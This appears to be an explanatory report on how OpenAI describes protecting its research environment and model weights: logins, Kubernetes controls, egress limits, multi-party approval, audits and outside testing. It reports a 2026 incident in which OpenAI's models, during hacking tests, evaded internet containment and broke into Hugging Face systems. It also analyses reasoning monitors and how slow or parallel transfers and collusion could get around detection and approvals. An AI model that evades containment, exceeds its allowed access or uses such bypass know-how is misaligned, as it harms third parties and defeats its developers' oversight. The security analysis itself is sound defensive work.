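# OpenAI's published account of securing its research infrastructure and model weights

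## What is OpenAI protecting, and from whom?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant. Since May 2024 it has published posts, policies and incident reports on how it protects the computers it uses to train its models and the files that store them. Most of these documents are written for readers who already know what the files are, why anyone would steal them, and who OpenAI thinks might try.

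### Weights and secrets

A trained AI model is stored as model weights. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes these as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" and as the product of algorithms, curated training data and large amounts of computing power. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough of the right hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

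Model weights are of little use offline, unlike the master keys behind website certificates and the "cold wallets" of cryptocurrency holders, which OpenAI mentions as secrets that can stay off the internet permanently. Customers have to reach a server that has the weights loaded, and researchers need them in the research environment, the clusters where OpenAI trains and tests models separately from the systems that serve customers. Both places are therefore targets, as are the credentials that give access to them.

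A theft of weights is also irreversible, unlike the theft of a password, which a company can replace. OpenAI's Control Room system halts a research model's output on the company's own machines within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI cannot do this to a copy on someone else's computers. The thief can keep running that copy and train it further, without the monitoring and account bans that OpenAI uses to police ChatGPT. A court order might work against a thief in California but would do little against a foreign intelligence service, in which case OpenAI could only wait for the stolen model to become obsolete.

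OpenAI also protects what it calls algorithmic secrets, its unpublished knowledge of how to train a model. Someone who steals these still needs data and computing power, so they benefit more slowly than someone who steals weights. But the knowledge also applies to the next model, and it is much harder to guard because an employee can take it away in a notebook or in memory. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) lists both algorithmic secrets and weights as things to protect, but calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect". A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Controls on the research environment do not prevent this, because the competitor gets the outputs by using the product.

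### Why the speed of the exit matters

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. Copying them out over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. If the connection is limited to ten megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. The slower connection gives the security team more than a week to notice a machine that keeps sending data to an unfamiliar address, while over the faster one the thief can finish before anyone reads the morning's alerts.

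This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, needs only a little over two days on the slow connection. One who sends the full file over ten slow routes at once needs less than a day. A speed cap therefore works only if it limits the combined speed of all routes.

A defender can limit how fast data leaves a network and where it goes. OpenAI's June 2024 post on its research infrastructure describes deny-by-default egress, which blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. This is a strong control until an attacker takes over something on the approved list, at which point speed matters again. The post gives no speed limit. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it limits the rate of access to unreleased model parameters through interfaces, but it did not give the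 rate.

A slow connection does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the conventional data-centre protections that OpenAI listed in May 2024 include a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. A slow connection does not protect algorithmic secrets either, because a page of notes crosses it in a fraction of a second and people can also pass secrets on in conversation.

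### Four kinds of attacker

Outside hackers must steal a credential or find a flaw to get into the system. OpenAI has had at least one intrusion that alarmed its staff. Fortune (2024) reported that afterward, technical program manager Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

States, the subject of that memo, can do what hackers do, but with far more money and patience, and they can also put pressure on people. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, and the cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Five people told Reuters, for *OpenAI Employees Warned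 About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said these workers believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology without much difficulty.

An insider threat can be an employee or contractor with legitimate access, or an outsider who has taken control of an employee's account. OpenAI gives account takeover as one reason for its access rules. It also worries about other companies' staff. In its May 2024 post, it asked for protection against unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians, and against adversaries who abuse those workers' credentials or corrupt the workers themselves. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported the most public case so far in November 2026. It said police had arrested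 a former OpenAI employee on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in the company's San Francisco offices, and that a federal judge had agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The accusation remains unproven. If the device existed, it could have recorded people discussing algorithmic secrets and plans, but it could not have captured weights.

The fourth and newest attacker is OpenAI's own models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had already listed loss of control among its risk categories, including a model "evading the controls" of its developer. A model differs from the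 human attackers in that the developer deliberately puts it inside the research environment and gives it computing power and tools.

These categories overlap. A state can recruit an insider, and a hacker with a stolen employee account looks like an insider to the system. RAND, an American research institute, avoids this problem by sorting attackers by capability. Sorting them by where they start is still useful for reading OpenAI's documents, because a login check that keeps out a hacker doesn't stop an employee who is authorized to log in.

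### The 2023 commitment and the 2025 update

OpenAI made its first prominent public promise on the subject in July 2023, when it agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the White House alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. One of these, as summarised in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights. "Unreleased" here most naturally refers to the weight files, since a company can sell access to a model to millions of people while keeping its weights secret.

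According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, each company would treat such weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. That last standard is relative, so a company that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights equally badly and still keep the promise.

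OpenAI reported on its progress in February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It presented the update as an account of pledges from the international AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, but the sentence on security closely follows the White House wording. OpenAI said it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. It also said it was safeguarding training environments and algorithmic secrets by implementing strict access controls, testing its defences with simulated attacks from inside and outside the company, and paying outsiders who report flaws. Including algorithmic secrets goes further than the 2023 commitment, which concerned weights.

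OpenAI named no specific safeguard against insiders, though, and readers of the update learn mainly that it had spent money. It had a reason to be careful, since an employee who knows how the company watches for theft can more easily avoid being caught, and in June 2024 it had openly declined to describe its detection controls. But it could have confirmed that the promised detection programme existed, or said roughly how many people could reach the weights, without helping a thief much.

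### The documents

The list below contains OpenAI's main publications on the security of its models and research systems. It leaves out OpenAI's posts about security products for customers. Several of the dates come from OpenAI's *Security* news page.

- 3 May 2024: *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, six measures for the industry to develop.
- 5 June 2024: *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, the design of the research environment.
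- September 2024: an update on safety and security practices, after a first review by the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- February 2025: *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*.
- April 2025: version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for severe risks, with two capability thresholds, High and Critical.
- 2025: a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, in which OpenAI promises partner governments protection against insiders, physical intrusion and supply-chain attacks.
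- 10 December 2025: a post in which OpenAI undertakes to plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.
- 28 May 2026: *Frontier Governance Framework*, on compliance with Californian and EU rules.
- 21 July 2026: the first disclosure by OpenAI (2026) of its part in the Hugging Face incident, with later updates.
- 4 August 2026: *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.
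- 7 August 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, an early warning that the Astra model might reach Critical.
- 18 August 2026: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on strengthening safeguards throughout training.
- 26 August 2026: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, with a full technical report.
- 1 September 2026: *Path to Astra*, the first Critical rating for cybersecurity.
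- 28 September 2026: *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe.
- 30 September 2026: *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.
- 23 October 2026: *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on offline training and tests of containment.
- 2 November 2026: a post in which OpenAI announces a security sprint with an outside firm, Cathedral.
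- 18 November 2026: *Managing frontier AI risk*, safeguards from research to public release.

Eleven of the nineteen documents appeared in the four months from 21 July 2026, and more than half of those are about containing models. The earlier documents are mostly about keeping people away from the model weights.

### Four questions for every claim

The documents mix engineering description with general reassurance, sometimes on the same page, so four questions apply to each claim: does OpenAI name the control, does it say what the control covers, is the control in force or only planned, and who outside OpenAI has checked it?

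Readers can hold OpenAI to a named control such as multi-party approval, which grants access only after more than one authorised person agrees. A former employee or an auditor could report whether that happens, whereas "strict access controls" might mean almost anything. What each control covers also matters, because a rule for the research environment may not apply to the servers behind ChatGPT, and a rule for weights may not protect algorithmic secrets.

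OpenAI's May 2024 post describes both planned and current security measures, and a hurried reader could take both as current. OpenAI proposes hardware that would keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip that uses them, but says the technology is immature and its success "far from given". Later in the post, it says it already uses its own models to analyse security data.

OpenAI's published account has the least detail on outside checks of its security. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tried to break into the research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the findings. The Frontier Governance Framework adds independent audits under SOC 2 and certification under ISO 27001, which are general information security standards. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that such standards would need AI-specific additions. Claims that no outsider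 has checked may still be true, and some checks stay confidential for good reason.

The February 2025 sentence about insiders does poorly on this test. OpenAI says the safeguards cover its research infrastructure and writes as if they exist, but it names none of them and cites no outside check. The entry on unreleased weights in the Frontier Governance Framework does better. It lists encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logs, all in the present tense, and is general only on the fourth question.

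## How did OpenAI say in 2024 that its research systems were built?

In May 2024, OpenAI published a post on infrastructure security that listed what it wanted the industry to develop. In June, it published another that described the research environment it was already running. Few AI companies had published such a description, and Chris McKay called the June post "a rare glimpse" in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

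OpenAI called the June post a "current snapshot" with "high-level details". It described "a series of research environments", all built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but did not say whether they all have the same controls.

A research cluster is harder to secure than most corporate systems. An unfamiliar program is a warning sign in a bank's payment system, which runs the same programs every day, but researchers write new programs all the time. Some researchers also need the model weights to do their jobs, so the design has to let them work while stopping anyone, including them, from stealing the weights.

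### Getting in

OpenAI uses Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, to verify who is logging in. The service assesses the risk of each new session. For example, an employee on a familiar laptop may pass with ordinary checks, while the same password entered on an unknown machine in another country triggers a request for more proof of identity. This makes a bought or guessed password less useful to a hacker.

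OpenAI also mentioned authentication tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every request. A thief who copies a token from an employee's laptop can skip the login page, so it matters whether the service keeps checking after login. OpenAI's sentence could mean either that Entra ID assesses the risk whenever someone uses a token, or only that the system uses tokens.

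The clusters are behind what OpenAI calls "modern VPN technology". A VPN, or virtual private network, carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel. In the usual arrangement, a machine outside the tunnel cannot contact the clusters, so an attacker would need an admitted device as well as a password. OpenAI did not say how devices are admitted or whether employees can use their own computers. Neither the VPN nor Entra ID does much to stop an employee from misusing their normal access.

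### Inside the cluster

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, assigns jobs to machines and runs each piece of a job in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Someone with full rights over Kubernetes controls everything on the cluster, so OpenAI uses role-based access control to divide those rights among roles. One role might let a researcher start jobs in their own team's area but not read another team's credentials. The aim is least privilege, which means each person or program gets only the access its task needs. This limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen account.

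The protection depends on roles being narrow. OpenAI acknowledged a tendency to rely on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles", and built an internal access tool, AccessManager, partly to steer staff towards more specific ones.

Role-based access control determines whether a researcher may start a job. Admission policies are rules about the job's settings, and Kubernetes refuses to run a job that breaks them. For example, the settings might put a container in "privileged" mode, which gives its program almost the same power as an administrator of the underlying machine. An attacker could then read the memory of other jobs on that machine, possibly including weights. OpenAI wrote that its policies control container privileges and network access, but it did not publish the rules.

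Even an unprivileged container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program break out of its container. For "some higher-risk tasks", OpenAI therefore used gVisor, a Google tool that puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute handles most of the program's requests itself and passes on only a limited set, so an attacker can reach much less of the real kernel. gVisor slows some programs down, which may be why OpenAI did not use it everywhere.

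OpenAI gave no examples of a higher-risk task. Running model-written code seems an obvious candidate now, but it may not have been one in 2024. In August 2026 the trade news site SecurityWeek reported that jobs at OpenAI executing model-generated or untrusted code "must now operate within stronger sandboxes" (isolated spaces for running programs). That suggests some of these jobs had weaker isolation until then.

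### Getting out

The main control the June post describes for traffic leaving the clusters is deny-by-default egress, which blocks outbound traffic except to approved destinations. Each approved destination is a possible way out, so OpenAI tries to keep the list short, mostly by using private links.

Cloud storage normally has a public internet address. A cluster using Azure storage would need permission to contact that address, and if the permission were too broad, it might also cover other Azure customers' storage accounts. A thief could then copy the model weights into their own account. A private link gives OpenAI's storage an address inside OpenAI's network, so the cluster no longer needs the public route.

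Private links can also help when a storage key is stolen. If storage accepts connections only from inside the network, the key is useless to anyone outside it. But adding a private link in Azure does not by itself close the public address. OpenAI said only that its links "reduce exposure to the Internet" and that it uses them "where offered".

A thief may not need to take over an approved destination, because any approved site that accepts public uploads, such as a code-sharing site, could receive stolen files. Researchers often need such sites to download software. OpenAI has not said what is on its list, how long it is, or whether anything inspects the traffic the list allows. In July 2026, its own models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

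### Keys and pipelines

An intruder who gets onto one machine will usually search it for passwords and keys to others. OpenAI keeps such secrets in key management services, which release them only to authorised users and programs, so fewer keys are stored in files. This protection does not help if the intruder has taken over a program that is allowed to fetch the key.

The systems that change the infrastructure are perhaps the most attractive target. OpenAI's engineers do not configure thousands of machines by hand. They write the settings as code, and automated pipelines test each change and apply it. The pipelines need sweeping rights to do this, so an attacker who controls one has no need of such rights themselves. SpecterOps (2026), a security firm that specialises in simulated attacks, described how this can begin with a single compromised developer's account, which "inherits GitHub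 permissions that expose CI secrets". (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated testing part of the pipeline, and GitHub is a site where developers store code.)

OpenAI limits who can create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines, and who can access the machines that run them. More than one person must approve a change before it is merged into the code that goes live. An attacker with one engineer's account could propose adding an address to the egress list, but a colleague would have to approve it.

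Someone with enough access could still open a network route by hand, outside the pipeline. OpenAI wrote that the pipelines enforce the expected settings on every change to the infrastructure, "usually multiple times per day". The next run should therefore close the route, provided that enforcement covers settings the latest change did not touch. But a thief with a fast connection could copy out the weights in a few hours, so OpenAI would have to notice the route before the next run to prevent the theft.

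### What the June post leaves open

OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with the phrase "These measures may include", which, read strictly, does not commit the company to any of them. The "may" was probably legal caution, since the entries in the list are in the present tense and OpenAI had already made some of the same claims without it. Earlier in the post it wrote that access to storage containing weights "requires multi-party approval", and that the egress policy denies traffic by default. Still, the "may" allows OpenAI to protect some weights less than others, as does the phrase "sensitive model weights", which OpenAI did not define.

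OpenAI wrote that research sometimes makes it "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". A compensating control replaces a rule that someone has waived. For example, security staff might closely monitor an unrestricted connection that a team has been given for a week. Most large organisations allow such exceptions. Their effect depends on how many there are, but OpenAI did not say how many it had granted, who could grant them, or whether they expired. The exceptions matter more than the "may" because they could apply to any of the controls in the post.

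The detection controls are the most important defense against insiders, who already have legitimate access. OpenAI withheld the details of these controls, so people outside the company cannot judge them.

### The six measures of May 2024

The six measures in the May post are goals. OpenAI listed them under the heading "Key investments for future capabilities" and wrote that achieving them "will require research, investment, and commitment". In June it cited the post in a passage on developing future controls.

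Trusted computing for AI chips, also called confidential computing, is the most technical of them. Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while they cross a network, but a chip cannot run a large model on encrypted weights at any practical speed. On an ordinary server, the main processor therefore decrypts the weights into the server's memory and copies them to the GPUs, the chips that run the model. Anyone who controls the server's operating system, such as a hacker or an administrator at the cloud company, can copy the weights while they are in memory.

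Confidential computing moves the decryption into the GPU. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the key never leaves it.
2. Before the chip receives any weights, it uses the key to sign a statement of what it is and what low-level software it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. A server that holds the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and the software version.
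4. If both are in order, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
5. The weights pass through the server's memory still encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally.

A hacker who controls the server then gets only encrypted data. OpenAI also hoped to encrypt weights for particular groups of GPUs, so that a stolen file would not run on a thief's machines. It wanted customers to be able to encrypt their data all the way from their computers to the GPU.

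This would not stop an insider who is allowed to run the model on approved chips and choose the software there, because that software could write the weights out again. It also would not help if the chip itself had a flaw. OpenAI noted that similar technologies on ordinary processors have "had their share of vulnerabilities", and that versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market.

OpenAI has not announced that trusted computing protects its research models. In March 2025, it wrote in *Security on the Path to AGI* that it was working with partners on "hardware-backed security solutions" for Stargate, its data-centre project. TechRadar reported a talk in which OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, included secure execution inside processors and accelerators among the safety measures the company was proposing. In August 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a security architect to bring hardware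 into line with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives a stronger hint that the models lack this protection. It lists encryption of weights "at rest and in transit", which covers storage and networks but not weights in use, which trusted computing is meant to protect. OpenAI called the list non-exhaustive, so the omission isn't proof, but a company that had solved such a hard problem would probably have mentioned it.

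Under the measure on network and tenant isolation, OpenAI wanted its most sensitive systems to be able to work offline, cut off from the internet. It avoided promising an "airgap", which usually means a system has no outside connection, because engineers still need some way in to manage the machines. The management network would therefore need equally careful isolation. The June controls fell short of offline operation because they let the cluster connect to a list of approved internet addresses.

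OpenAI wanted guarantees that someone who breaks into the systems of one cloud customer, or tenant, could not reach weights stored in another's, and that the cloud company's staff could not reach them either. OpenAI cannot provide these guarantees alone because its research environment runs on Azure.

For data centres, OpenAI combined familiar precautions, such as guarding the building and requiring two people for sensitive work, with ideas for research. One idea was a remote "kill switch" that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. The switch itself would need strong protection, because an attacker who triggered it could destroy months of work.

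OpenAI also asked for audit standards written for AI and for more use of AI in cyber defence. The last measure was research into how to defeat the other five. OpenAI wrote that the defences should overlap so that the system holds when one fails.

Readers could easily mistake these measures for working controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported in May 2024 that the company "has introduced six security measures". OpenAI later encouraged the same mistake in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), which answered a questionnaire for a G7 scheme under which AI developers describe how they manage risks. Asked what measures kept its weights secure, OpenAI listed the six measures and referred readers to the May 2024 post for "additional technical detail". It did not mention the June post, which described existing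 controls. The answer also claimed several protections in the present tense, including cryptography and real-time monitoring, but in general terms.

### Who has tested the research environment?

In its June post, OpenAI mentioned one outside penetration test, in which an unnamed consultancy was authorised to try to break into the research environment. OpenAI did not say when the test took place or how far the testers got. It added that its internal red team, staff who act as attackers, performs "deep assessments".

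In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that the testing firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks "across our infrastructure, including corporate, cloud and production environments". Production environments are those that serve customers. The research clusters run in a cloud, so this description may cover them, but OpenAI did not mention them and published no findings in the post.

SpecterOps confirmed in April 2026 that it had worked with red teams and defenders at OpenAI, but said nothing about results. Testing firms normally keep clients' weaknesses confidential, so this silence is not a sign of trouble. SpecterOps was also in the first group of organisations to get special access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and Frank (2026) wrote in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* that it belongs to an OpenAI partner programme. Because of these ties, any praise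 it gave OpenAI's defences would carry somewhat less weight.

Customers can learn a little about tests of OpenAI's products. OpenAI promises in its contract terms to run penetration tests on "the Services" at least once a year and to provide summary details on request. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024), an example of what a customer gets, gives the test dates, 11 to 15 December 2023, and states that the attestation contains no details of vulnerabilities or findings.

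The independent audits and certificates that OpenAI cited in the Frontier Governance Framework are also about products. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages security. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* page, updated in July 2026, lists ten products covered by these and similar programmes, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the developer platform, but not the research environment. A page about products might leave that out anyway, but OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers can read audit documents, also describes the ISO 27001 certificate as covering three services for customers.

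These audits are probably some evidence of how well OpenAI protects the weights behind ChatGPT, which sit on systems that serve customers, but they are weak evidence about unreleased models on a research cluster. In June 2024 OpenAI had been more careful, writing that it was still "exploring compliance regimes" for the research environment and that protecting weights would need custom rules.

OpenAI's bug bounty is open to anyone and pays for reports of flaws. It launched in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". By then it had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). About a year later DIGIT, a technology news site, put the total at 417, so OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in that year as in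 the first two. The average payout over the latest three months was $590.95, so OpenAI evidently judged most of the flaws minor.

The bounty provides little evidence about whether weights could be stolen, because most bounty hunters can test only what they can reach from the internet, and the research clusters sit behind a VPN. TechTarget reported when the programme began that it excluded attacks using stolen or leaked credentials, as well as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These are among the most likely ways into the research environment, though there are good reasons to exclude them, since a company cannot invite strangers to deceive its staff.

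OpenAI has been more open about outside testing of its products than of its research environment. It published an account of how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The next reported tests of the research environment came after the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and have red teams attack them.

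## Who can get at the model weights, and who has to approve it?

Someone who has logged in to OpenAI's research environment still needs permission to open the storage that holds model weights. In June 2024 OpenAI described how staff get that permission through AccessManager, its internal access tool. OpenAI's later documents give less detail.

### From request to expiry

A researcher who wants to compare two versions of an unreleased model would start by searching AccessManager for the storage that holds their files. GPT-4, which OpenAI had connected to the tool, would then suggest roles that grant access to it. One role might grant access to the weights of every model the company has trained, and another only to those of the model she is studying. Busy people tend to request the broad role because it is sure to work, and they may not know that a narrower one exists.

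GPT-4 only suggests roles, and OpenAI relies on the employee making the request and the approvers to catch a bad suggestion. An approver might still assume that the software has already found the narrowest role and check less carefully.

AccessManager sends the request to approvers determined by a policy attached to the role or resource. No single team has to handle every request, and the people closest to a resource usually know who needs it. But they are also more likely to be friends with the researcher or to want her project finished. OpenAI has not said whether the approvers for weights include anyone from its security team.

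OpenAI can make each access policy "stringent or flexible". It wrote that access to research-environment storage containing model weights requires multi-party approval. But a role needs this approval only if its policy requires it, so someone first has to recognise that the storage holds weights. If a researcher saved a spare copy of the weights in her team's general folder, the folder's own policy would presumably apply, and it might be a flexible one.

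After the approvals, the researcher opens the files through Azure, which checks her identity and permissions itself. Her access ends "after a specified period of time" unless she renews it. OpenAI did not say how long that period is or whether the approvers review renewals.

### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, and eight managers can approve requests to read the model weights. Every week, five employees who haven't had access before need it for up to two weeks. At first, one approval is enough, managers can approve their own requests, and nobody loses access. After a year, 260 employees (5 × 52) have access and the eight managers could give it to themselves, so 268 people could copy the weights without anyone's help.

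The company then makes each grant expire after two weeks. Only the ten people (5 × 2) who asked in the last two weeks have access, though eight managers could still approve themselves. If the company also requires a second approval, a manager needs a colleague's agreement, and the number of people who have access or could give it to themselves falls from 18 to ten.

Some people may not need AccessManager at all. Say four administrators run the storage, and 60 researchers run jobs that load the weights automatically. If none of these people overlap, the totals look like this:

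| Rules in force | People who could copy the weights alone |
|---|---|
| Permanent access, one approval | 268 |
| Two-week access, one approval | 18 |
| Two-week access, two approvals | 10 |
| The same, counting storage administrators | 14 |
| The same, also counting researchers whose jobs load the weights | 74 |

In this example, a thief who steals a random employee's account has about a 27% chance of getting the weights under the original rules and a 1% chance under the strictest ones. Counting administrators and researchers with running jobs raises the second figure to about 7%. Approval rules for storage greatly reduce the risk, but most of what remains comes from people those rules don't cover.

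If everyone renews three times, each person has access for eight weeks, and the number of people with access at any one time rises from ten to 40. Expiry also does little to stop a patient insider, because each of the same 260 people still gets two weeks of access during the year, far longer than it takes to copy the weights over a fast connection.

### Ways around the approvers

An administrator who can create storage accounts and repair their permissions can often add themselves to the list of readers in Azure without sending a request to AccessManager. OpenAI requires a second approver for infrastructure code, but that approver would not catch an administrator who changes Azure's settings by hand, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone can do so. In the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to limit access in line with "separation of duties", the principle that no one person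 should control every step of a sensitive task. Applied here, the principle would stop storage administrators from editing the logs that record who opened the storage.

Two approvers who collude can let anyone in, but a foreign intelligence service would have to corrupt two people instead of one, and either might report the approach. Deceiving the approvers is probably easier than corrupting them. Suppose an approver accepts a well-written false request one time in 20. If one approval is enough, a thief with a stolen account who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of success. If two approvers must agree and they judge independently, each attempt succeeds one time in 400, and the thief's chance over 20 attempts falls to about 5%. If the second approver trusts the first and accepts half of what the first accepted, the thief's chance rises to 40%. Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the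 second approver doesn't read the request. If someone reviews refusals, they should also notice 20 false requests from one account.

The approvers judge a request when it arrives, but they don't control what happens in the session afterwards. A thief who takes over the researcher's laptop a day later, or copies the token that keeps her logged in, gets the access they approved. Expiry removes old permissions that a thief might otherwise find, but a thief who gets in earlier can use the access until it expires.

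Access through running jobs is the hardest to restrict. A training job keeps decrypted weights in memory for as long as it runs, which may be months. The job can continue after the researcher's permission to read the storage expires, and anyone who can run commands inside the job could copy the weights from memory. Training jobs also periodically save their progress in files called checkpoints, each containing a full set of weights.

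A thief who copies weights from a job still has to get them out of the network. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was adding "exfiltration detection, and volumetric detection" to approved connections. Volumetric detection means watching for unusual amounts of data, which suits weights well because the files are large. It would do little against a thief who sends them slowly enough to blend in with ordinary traffic.

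The technical report also gives the best public evidence of how widely copies of model weights can spread. An unreleased model, used by only "a small number of OpenAI personnel", had driven most of the July break-in. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed, presumably because few people were using it. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which normally means re-encrypting them with new keys.

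OpenAI took up to six more days to deal with that checkpoint, while much of the company was working on the response. The delay suggests that OpenAI had no complete, up-to-date list of the models in that family and where they were running. Without such a list, nobody can be sure that the strict policy covers every copy. The delay does not show that anyone had unapproved access to the checkpoint.

### Copying the weights or using the model

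An employee can use an unreleased model without being able to copy it. They send a prompt to a server that has the weights loaded, and the server returns only the model's output. Many more people need to use new models than need to read the weights. Someone testing whether a model writes good code, for example, has no reason to open them.

Using a model still carries risks. An employee could collect enough outputs to train another model by distillation, or use an internal version that lacks the public version's safeguards. In July 2026, the danger came from the model itself, which had tools and was given a task it could not solve by legitimate means.

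OpenAI separates the two kinds of access most clearly in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. For unreleased weights, it listed multi-party approval and "detailed logging" among its controls. In a separate entry on "interface access to model parameters", it wrote that only authorised personnel have such access, that it regularly reviews the access controls, and that it limits the rate of access and can monitor it. This entry does not mention approval by more than one person. On logging, OpenAI wrote only that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged", which leaves open whether it always records who is given access.

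"Interface access to model parameters" is also an unclear phrase. It probably covers ordinary use, in which a server uses the parameters (the weights) to produce an answer without revealing them. It could also cover research tools that read the parameters directly, for example to study how a model works internally. A low rate limit could make copying the whole model through such a tool take months. In ordinary use, a rate limit slows down distillation, but OpenAI can't set it very low without stopping its researchers' work, because they often run thousands of prompts in a single test.

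Since July 2026 OpenAI has disclosed more about how it restricts and monitors models while they are in use. Immediately after the incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. By late August, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations that used tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covered every use with tools. On 18 November EconoTimes reported that monitoring extended to most internal uses, including all those involving tools.

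OpenAI designed this monitoring mainly to catch models that misbehave. An employee who saves thousands of good answers, using no tools, might not trigger it, because the model would be doing what the employee asked. OpenAI's other controls on staff might catch that employee, but the company has not described any meant to detect this pattern.

### How the wording on approval changed

In October 2023, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights, but did not mention approvals. The first specific rule, from June 2024, required multi-party approval for access to storage that holds weights. In February 2025, OpenAI returned to the general promise, but also pointed readers to the more detailed description of its research systems (OpenAI, 2025).

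In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that access "must be strictly limited", that strong multi-factor authentication must protect it, and that it "may require additional approvals". The shift from "must" to "may" looks deliberate. A company could let one manager approve access to the weights of its best model and still comply with this wording.

The 2025 sentence may be less strict because it covers more than the June 2024 one, rather than because OpenAI retreated. The earlier sentence was about storage that contains weights, while the later one was about "access" for "all models", which could include an employee typing a question into a test version. Requiring two people to approve that would be impractical. The framework also added a duty to log and review access, which the June post had not stated. Still, OpenAI could have kept the stricter rule for weights and a looser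 one for everything else. In the same appendix, it wrote that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review".

Multi-party approval reappeared in the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists it in the present tense as an example of the access controls on unreleased weights. OpenAI therefore probably never dropped the practice, though this is not proof. When OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, it said the document covered specific regulatory obligations, while the Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework is nevertheless more specific about approval for access to weights. It is also harder to weaken quietly, because OpenAI committed to publish material updates within 30 days and explain them, though OpenAI decides whether removing one example from a list would count as material.

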